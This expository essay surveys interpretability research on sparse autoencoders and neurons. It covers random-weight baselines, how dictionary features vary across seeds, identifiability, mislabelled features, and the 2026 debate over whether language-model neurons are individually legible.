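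*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that measuring methods often create the features they appear to find. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested a large number of spots separately, and some passed by luck. If each of 600 tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 30 false alarms can be expected. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when there are more tests.

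The paper repeats the experiment with BERT, an older language model. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some, and a probe also did better than guessing. The usual correction would remove the correlations, but it wouldn't help in harder cases, where a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

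### Networks with random weights

A random network can beat chance because it still receives real text. Its layers scramble the vector for "awful" in a similar way each time, so a probe can learn to recognize the result. Comparing a trained network with chance therefore credits training with information that was already in the words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a fairer comparison. The researcher applies the method to the trained network, then to B copies with random weights, and computes

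p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the customary 0.05.

On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The third test used a probe to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than random layers.

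The test can therefore distinguish learned structure from inherited structure, at least for places. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the null result. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a task that depends less on single words might have revealed more.

SAEs face the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 entries from each SAE. A language model described each entry based on the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which words activated the entry in other examples.

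The trained and random versions of the largest model scored about the same, but the random versions of the smallest model scored worse than the trained version. In a control, each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that a network needs only consistent word vectors, not training, to score well.

Simple algebra shows why. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W. The result is

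Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂).

The directions have changed, but the same two ingredients are present in the same amounts, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers also contain steps such as ReLU, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with ReLU preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

The word "papers" is in the text and the activations carry it, so an SAE entry for it in a random network is not purely an invention of the method. But the entry does not show that the network learned the concept of a paper.

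Heap and colleagues also found that the trained and random networks differ in the range of words their entries respond to. Most entries in the random networks responded to one word or a handful, at every depth, while entries in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, and some of those still fitted their descriptions well. That is roughly what one would expect of a concept, since people can write about danger without using the word. But a wide range isn't enough by itself to show that an entry matches a concept, because the entries in the control condition had the widest range and made no sense.

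### Dictionaries with random directions

Another way to test an SAE is to keep the trained network and stop the SAE from learning properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this with SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In one version, they froze every dictionary entry in a random direction. In a milder version, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

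The restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on the standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on how well descriptions predicted activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe had to recognise a concept from a single entry. The researchers also tested editing, for example by swapping entries so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on editing and the ordinary ones 0.72.

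These results cast doubt on the tests, but the milder version is less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn 37 degrees towards it, which raises their cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) from 0 to 0.6. When the directions could not move at all, the SAEs did clearly worse on some tests. They explained 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs, and their editing scores fell to about 0.6. Learned directions therefore seem to matter, although single-entry probing shows little of this difference, because a few of the 73,728 random directions in a dictionary will match almost any concept by luck.

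Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right, because a faulty evaluation might give the same score to SAEs that differ in quality.

### The same data with a different seed

Before training, an SAE's weights are random numbers determined by a number called the seed. The seed is unrelated to the network under study, so if an SAE discovers the network's features, changing the seed should have little effect on which features it finds.

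Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each SAE had 32,768 entries. An algorithm paired entries between the two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if its weights for detecting a feature and its direction for rebuilding it both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is a strict limit in hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle.

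Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Two larger SAEs with 131,072 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30 per cent of their entries.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short fragments inside longer words. A reader who saw only the first SAE would probably have accepted the entry as a feature of the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

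Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with a penalty on total activity were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the penalty had found more than 90 per cent of entries in common.

Too little training data can also make an SAE's entries irreproducible, even when the SAE rebuilds activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its entries closely matched entries in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

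Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more hopeful account. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed, and found that an average entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Few entries were close to this average, because many reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

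Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries mostly responded to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent of those for stable entries.

Individual unstable entries in one SAE did not reappear in another, but taken together, their directions covered much the same part of the space in both. The SAEs may divide the same region along different directions, so that a direction in one has no exact counterpart in the other. On this account, the region is a property of GPT-2, while the individual directions depend on the seed. Some overlap was to be expected because the region was large, with an effective size of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. Still, the result is a good reason to treat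 groups of unstable entries as possible evidence about a network, even when naming any single entry would be unjustified.

### When the data can fix a unique set of concepts

The random seed matters most when several descriptions fit the data equally well. Statisticians call a set of hidden quantities identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the quantities are listed.

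Suppose a network stores two independent quantities along two perpendicular directions, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. The activations form a round cloud. If someone turns the axes by 30 degrees, the cloud looks the same and the new coordinates are also independent and bell-shaped, so no amount of data can show which pair of directions the network uses. If both quantities are usually zero, most of the points lie along two arms, which run in the directions the network uses. This is the main theoretical reason to hope that sparse methods work.

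Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general treatment. They treat concepts as hidden causes of activations. A model in their sense states how often each concept occurs and what activations it produces. Their simplest example has two possible activations, u and v, each of which occurs half the time. One model explains this with concepts a and b:

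- a occurs 3/4 of the time and produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3.
- b occurs 1/4 of the time and always produces v.

Then u occurs 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, as it should. A second model has two equally common concepts, c and d; c always produces u, and d always produces v. Both models fit perfectly. But when v occurs, a and b are equally likely under the first model, while under the second the concept must be d. The two models therefore give the activation different meanings, and more data from the same source can't show which is correct.

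To rule out such cases, Squires and Ravikumar require the candidate models to share the same kind of noise, which must not destroy the information needed to recover how often each concept occurs. Their main theorem compares two sets of transformations that redefine the concepts. Those in the first set preserve the assumptions about how concepts are distributed, and those in the second preserve the assumptions about how concepts produce activations. If only harmless changes belong to both sets, the data determine the concepts. In the example of the round cloud, rotations belong to both sets, so the concepts are not identifiable. If the independent quantities don't follow bell curves, rotating them makes them dependent, which excludes rotations from the first set.

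The theorem simplifies proofs that used to need separate arguments for each method. It assumes unlimited data, and it does not establish whether a particular language model satisfies its assumptions. Even if the set of concepts is unique, it may not match human concepts.

An SAE can fail to recover features even when they are present in the data. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs explained about two thirds of the variation, which would normally look respectable, but recovered almost none of the features, and one found just 3. All four were given the same data, so the other designs or their training were at fault. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE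 recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Even in the best recent case for real, discoverable features, SAEs miss the rare ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from one large dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the same vectors exactly must use at least twice as many entries for at least one input. For example, someone could invent the word "sidewalktree" for a tree beside a pavement, but would then need a clumsy phrase for a tree in a field. Under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small should still contain the most common features, and larger ones should keep them and add rarer ones.

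Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, never exceeded 15 per cent.

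They also found entries that resulted from the dictionary's size. One entry in the 4,096-entry SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate entries in the largest SAE. The "Korean citation" in the two-neuron example is a similar artefact, except that the dictionary there had one entry too many.

The 70 per cent is hard to explain if the features are simply products of the SAE. It doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because a large dictionary can keep most of the common features from a small one while its other entries change from seed to seed. But the theory assumes that atomic features exist. Persistence supports that assumption but doesn't prove it, because features produced by a bias that every SAE shares would also persist.

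### Names that fit only the strongest examples

A direction can be real, stable and useful to the network but still be mislabeled. When a language model labels an SAE entry from the examples that activate it most strongly, it has to produce a description in words, so it is likely to use a human concept whether or not one fits.

Ronge and colleagues found a clear case in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. The automatic label of one entry was "references to coffee", but the entry responded to both coffee and coffins because it detected the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model still wrote about burial but used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

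Standard scoring can easily miss such a mistake. Suppose a test uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't. If 48 of the activating texts are about coffee, 2 are about coffins, and none of the other 50 mentions coffee, the label "coffee" classifies 98 of the 100 texts correctly. To find the error, someone has to think of testing the label on texts about coffins.

Other labels were wrong in the same way. An entry labelled as references to Morocco responded to other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography. But a different coffee entry, in layer 18, passed the obvious checks. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. The label "coffee" was about right for this entry but wrong for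 the earlier one, and a reader could not tell this from the labels alone.

Automatic labels can misdescribe what an entry responds to. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, one entry was most active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions, but its automatic description referred to people or entities with authority over something.

The choice of texts can mislead human readers too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that activated parts of BERT most strongly. Sentences from one collection often seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another collection suggested a different theme for the same part. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the collections, each of which contains only a narrow range of English sentences.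 For instance, if a part responds to both praise and dates, its strongest examples in film reviews may all be praise, and those in an encyclopedia may all be dates. Even a careful reader who saw only one of these collections would describe the part too narrowly.

Labelling can also hide non-human features. Such a feature would probably get a poor description, and so a poor score, even if the network relied on it heavily. Anyone who keeps only the high-scoring entries will end up with a dictionary that makes the network's features look more human than they are.

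### Controls for a claimed feature

Researchers usually check a feature by intervening on the network, but the result of a single intervention can fit several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the network still works, so A seems to explain the behaviour. If the researcher switches off A instead, B seems to explain it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. The researcher can find out more by setting X to 0 and forcing each unit to 1 in turn. The output changes both times, so both units can affect it.

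Together, these studies suggest five checks for a feature that someone claims to have found in a trained network:

- The evidence for it should be stronger than the same method yields on copies of the network with random weights. Some copies should keep the original word vectors, to show whether the later layers add anything.
- It should beat the best match from an equally large dictionary of random directions, since a large dictionary offers many chances for a lucky match.
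- It should reappear with other seeds, other training texts and other dictionary sizes, or belong to a group of directions that does. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always report stability across seeds. Rare features vary most, so a rare feature that fails this check may still be real.
- Its name should predict weak activations as well as strong ones, in several kinds of text, and should survive near misses such as coffins for coffee.
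- Removing it and strengthening it should both change the output as the name predicts, and by more than an equally large change in a random direction does.

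## Are neurons the network's own units, and do they match concepts?

An SAE's dictionary depends on the seed, size and training texts chosen for the SAE. Neurons avoid this dependence because engineers build them into the network, which computes with them on every input. If people could understand neurons one at a time, they would have much less reason to worry about artefacts of the method.

Most interpretability researchers gave up on single neurons because so many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes moving beyond the neuron as the field's consensus. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for that consensus. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

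### One neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues interpreted it as mixing unrelated things, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. A Chinese press account of his essay (高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*) lists other things that activate it, including pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation.

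The earlier reading relied on feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture to raise a neuron's activation. The method can add any detail that raises the activation. InceptionV1 had trained on a huge number of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures, and a neuron that responds to an outline could look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the search close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for what suppresses the neuron most.

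The round shapes help an analyst guess what the neuron measures, but they matter less in the network's computation. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so its later layers receive zero from this neuron for both a wheel and a blank wall.

The mixture could be in the network or in the categories people bring to it. Sorting the photographs that most activate the neuron by object gives at least two groups, while sorting them by outline gives one. New pictures can test which description is right. If the neuron detects a V shape, a bare V on white paper should activate it and a round-faced cat should not. If it detects cats and cars, the results should be reversed.

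An imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two pictures. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron in the image network ResNet50 that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both dials, and someone could say that a bird's long neck looks like the hand of a clock. Anyone who proposes such an explanation should have to predict the neuron's response to new pictures before measuring it.

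### A car among the dog neurons

Even a neuron that really does mix concepts wouldn't prove superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network can store features at right angles to one another and still have mixed neurons, because the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent lipstick as (0.71, 0.71) and wild boars as (0.71, −0.71). The two features fit in two dimensions without interference, but the first neuron responds equally to both.

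*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains mixed neurons this way, as the result of an ordinary change of coordinates. It adds that activation functions encourage a network to align its features with its neurons but don't force it to. Alignment would help in the example, because ReLU would otherwise replace the −0.71 with zero, and the network would lose part of its representation of boars.

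Stronger evidence for superposition came from a circuit in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues described in 2020. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. Olah and colleagues thought the network was saving space by storing the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高, his team traced the connections, cut some of them, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. The signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he and Olah showed, and that he knows of no other in anyone else's work.

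If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network no longer counts as one. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that features can overlap when a network has too few dimensions, but they don't show how often this happens in real networks.

### Growing by offshoots

Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, and during training it extends to related things and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", where the letters "i" and "y" never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron a mixture.

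Words gain meanings in a similar way. English speakers use "head" for a part of the body, the person who runs a school and the foam on a beer. Each extension of the meaning makes sense, but a learner who had seen only the last two uses might think they shared a word by coincidence.

Under superposition, the pairing of two things in one neuron would be largely accidental. The network would pair them because they rarely occur together, so confusing them would do little harm, and a second training run could easily produce different pairs. Under recursive generalization, the things in a neuron are connected and may well occur together, as "diy" and "do it yourself" do in an article about shelves. A second run might produce different offshoots, but they should also make sense.

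Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design and tracked the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find. He reports that they were beginning to respond to reasonably related things. But deciding what is reasonably related takes judgement, and with enough steps one can connect lipstick to a wild boar. Such a chain of associations is more convincing when snapshots from training show its links appearing in order than when someone builds it afterwards from the finished neuron.

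In another experiment, he shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. He reports that all ten neurons were readable but broader. Superposition would seem to predict ten unreadable mixtures instead, since signals can't bypass this layer. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata saw the same pattern in versions of a newer image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for cars, while a large one had neurons for many specific cars.

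The toy networks may have behaved differently because of their task. Elhage and colleagues trained them to recover every property separately, so merging two properties always made their output less accurate. A network that only has to name the object in a photograph can often treat two angles of curve as the same. How strongly the experiment counts against superposition therefore depends on how accurate the squeezed network remained. If it could no longer classify difficult photographs correctly, it had less to store.

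### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Neurons in most current language models can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones. Such a neuron takes two weighted sums of its input x, a gate g·x and a value u·x, and outputs

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z).

The gate acts roughly like a switch. If the gate is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so a value of 2 produces an activation of 5.7 and a value of −2 produces −5.7. If the gate is −3, a value of 2 produces only −0.3. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is the activation and w is a vector that is the same for every input. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and counts them separately.

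In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. These figures are for poles, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes.

The scores from 2023 were much lower. The typical neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

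Part of the difference comes from the models. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only 512 neurons, so each neuron had to represent many features. Cammarata reports that newer designs of image networks raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent, with no change in size or training data.

The tools for interpreting neurons have also changed. An automated tool listed seemingly unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. The tool analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. Research agents can now run many such checks on every neuron.

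The standard of success also changed, so the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable. The rater in the study by Bricken and colleagues saw examples from the whole range of a neuron's activity. Cammarata gives more weight to strong activations, and says that his figure depends on the chosen threshold. The *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Ignoring such responses is fair only if the network makes little use of them.

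### Strong activations and written descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of the model's many blocks of neurons. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Weak activations do seem to matter little, at least for predicting ordinary text.

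Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare extra mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe similar findings in the opposite way, calling polysemanticity widespread. They also split neurons' activity into distinct modes, and the resulting explanations matched the activations much better than a single summary did. Both groups describe neurons as having a few modes each, so they disagree partly over what to call a neuron with one main function and some minor ones.

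Tigges and colleagues also had research agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with the values that the judge predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. For example, if removing a neuron does 10 points of damage and the best possible replacement would repair 8, the predicted values repair about 5.8.

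Random text is an easy comparison. A judge given only the label "Colorado" will rarely make mistakes on it, because few random passages are about tornadoes. The label "coffee" could likewise pass for a detector that responds to "coff". Predicting activations token by token is harder, and the result of 73 per cent suggests that the descriptions capture most of what matters but leave out a good deal.

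The agents could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description names something the neuron responds to. It doesn't show that the description is complete, because a page full of the word "coffee" would also strongly activate the "coff" detector.

### What a neuron adds to the output

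Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap look instead at what a neuron contributes. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on questions about password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a mixture, and an earlier automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

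Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret neurons' contributions. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to give a fixed way of translating an internal vector into the words it makes more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

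They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Individual facts are spread more widely, so researchers usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact.

The 1 per cent figure is not comparable with the share of mixed neurons in older studies. For example, the John neuron would count against legibility if one grouped its inputs by subject, but it counts in favour if one reads its output. Reading outputs is sensible because a neuron affects the rest of the network only through its output. However, a lens that produces words is poorly suited to finding contributions that no word describes. The lens is also imprecise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add noise that corrupts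 its average.

### Neurons against SAE entries

If neurons are good units, researchers should be able to explain a behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE entries. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model sees "The secretaries near the cars" and should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers kept a small set of neurons, the circuit C, and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. They measured

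faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the whole model prefers "have" by 4 points, the circuit by 3.8 and the empty model by none, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, which is roughly what SAE entries achieve. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because they treated an MLP block's output as its neurons, and because they used a noisier method to estimate which units matter. The block has already mixed its neurons together by the time it produces its output, so using that output made circuits about 100 times larger. Neurons also avoid the error that an SAE always introduces by approximating the model.

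A small circuit need not consist of meaningful parts. In image networks, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no strong relation between how rarely a unit is active and how well people could interpret it. But Arora and colleagues found some evidence that the parts can be meaningful. When the model they studied had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

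DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image networks and found that the easily interpretable ones were no more important than the confusing ones, which made focusing on interpretable neurons seem like a distraction. Tigges and colleagues report nearly the opposite for single activations in a language model. They find that the model depends more on stronger activations, which they can also describe more precisely.

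### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

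| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take more than three days at one per second. Each neuron could still be legible, but having so many to read weakens the impression that sparsity makes a large model easy to follow.

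The same study questions how sparse the model of Tigges and colleagues really is. Tigges and colleagues had left out the block that every token passes through. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent. Neurons in a mixture of experts may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

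Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center and puts the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 per cent (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

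The November papers came out after all of these comments. They partly answer Potts's comment but don't really answer Hilton's, because knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

Another criticism concerns the texts on which descriptions are tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has foreseen, so descriptions should also hold up on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and on random sequences whose pattern the model has to learn on the spot. testingthewaters also suggests comparing an explanation with what a reader could learn from the prompt alone. These are fair demands, especially since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that parts of BERT seemed to have different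 themes in different collections of text.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons could be mostly free of superposition even if it is common elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, an average of 112 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles.

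This would explain how both sides could be right about what they measured. Arora and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, and Cammarata all looked at neurons inside MLP blocks. The new results don't remove the need for SAEs, or something like them, to study the vectors that pass between layers. Linsefors gives reasons for her view but states it as a belief, and nobody has yet used the same method to measure both the MLP neurons and the vectors between layers in one model.

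### People's ratings of neurons and dictionary features

The strongest evidence against neurons comes from human judgements of image networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 481 participants, who gave 16,835 responses. In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine for contrast, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time. The unit was a neuron in half of the conditions and an entry from a learned dictionary in the other half.

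Participants did consistently better with dictionary entries, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also added a control because people could do well in earlier versions of the task for the wrong reason, probably by matching the kind of object instead of the visual pattern. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, were less interpretable than its directions of greatest variation.

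The design somewhat favoured the dictionary. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, learned ten dictionary entries from the layer's activations on them, and used the entry that was most often the strongest. The participants therefore compared a whole neuron, including any secondary patterns it responded to, with a single prominent pattern from those photographs. The neurons might have done better if their responses had also been split into separate patterns.

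The study also used old networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Cammarata agrees that the deep layers of early image networks are messy and blames their architecture, so he would also expect an advantage that grows with depth in these two. The study is still the best direct evidence of what people can recognise, because most of the 2026 results on language models use a language model or a researcher as the judge. To settle the matter, someone would have to repeat the experiment on the newer image networks that Cammarata considers clean.

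### A description is not yet a concept

A neuron can have an accurate description without corresponding to any category that people already use. So even if a short description predicted the activity of nearly every neuron, it wouldn't follow that neurons match human concepts.

If Cammarata is right, the cat and car neuron probably matches a human concept. Everyone can recognise a V shape, although hardly anyone would use it to sort photographs of animals and vehicles. The "iy" neuron doesn't match a concept, even though its description is short and every part of it is familiar, because nobody has a category that contains only the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself". The John neuron is a borderline case. People have the concept of the name John, but the neuron seems to help produce a word, whichever John the text is about.

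A neuron can have a clear description without matching a human concept. People and language models write descriptions in ordinary words, so every description is made of human concepts, but it may need several of them, joined into a category that nobody uses, such as "cars or cats". One could measure how close a neuron is to a human concept by cutting its description down to the best single concept and seeing how much accuracy is lost. If "Colorado" alone predicts the neuron's activity nearly as well as the full description, the neuron is close to a human concept. If the prediction gets much worse without a list of five exceptions, people can describe the neuron but don't share its category.

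Tigges and colleagues characterise a neuron by its role in the computation. For them, whether the texts that activate it are similar in meaning is a secondary question. They also point out that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept.

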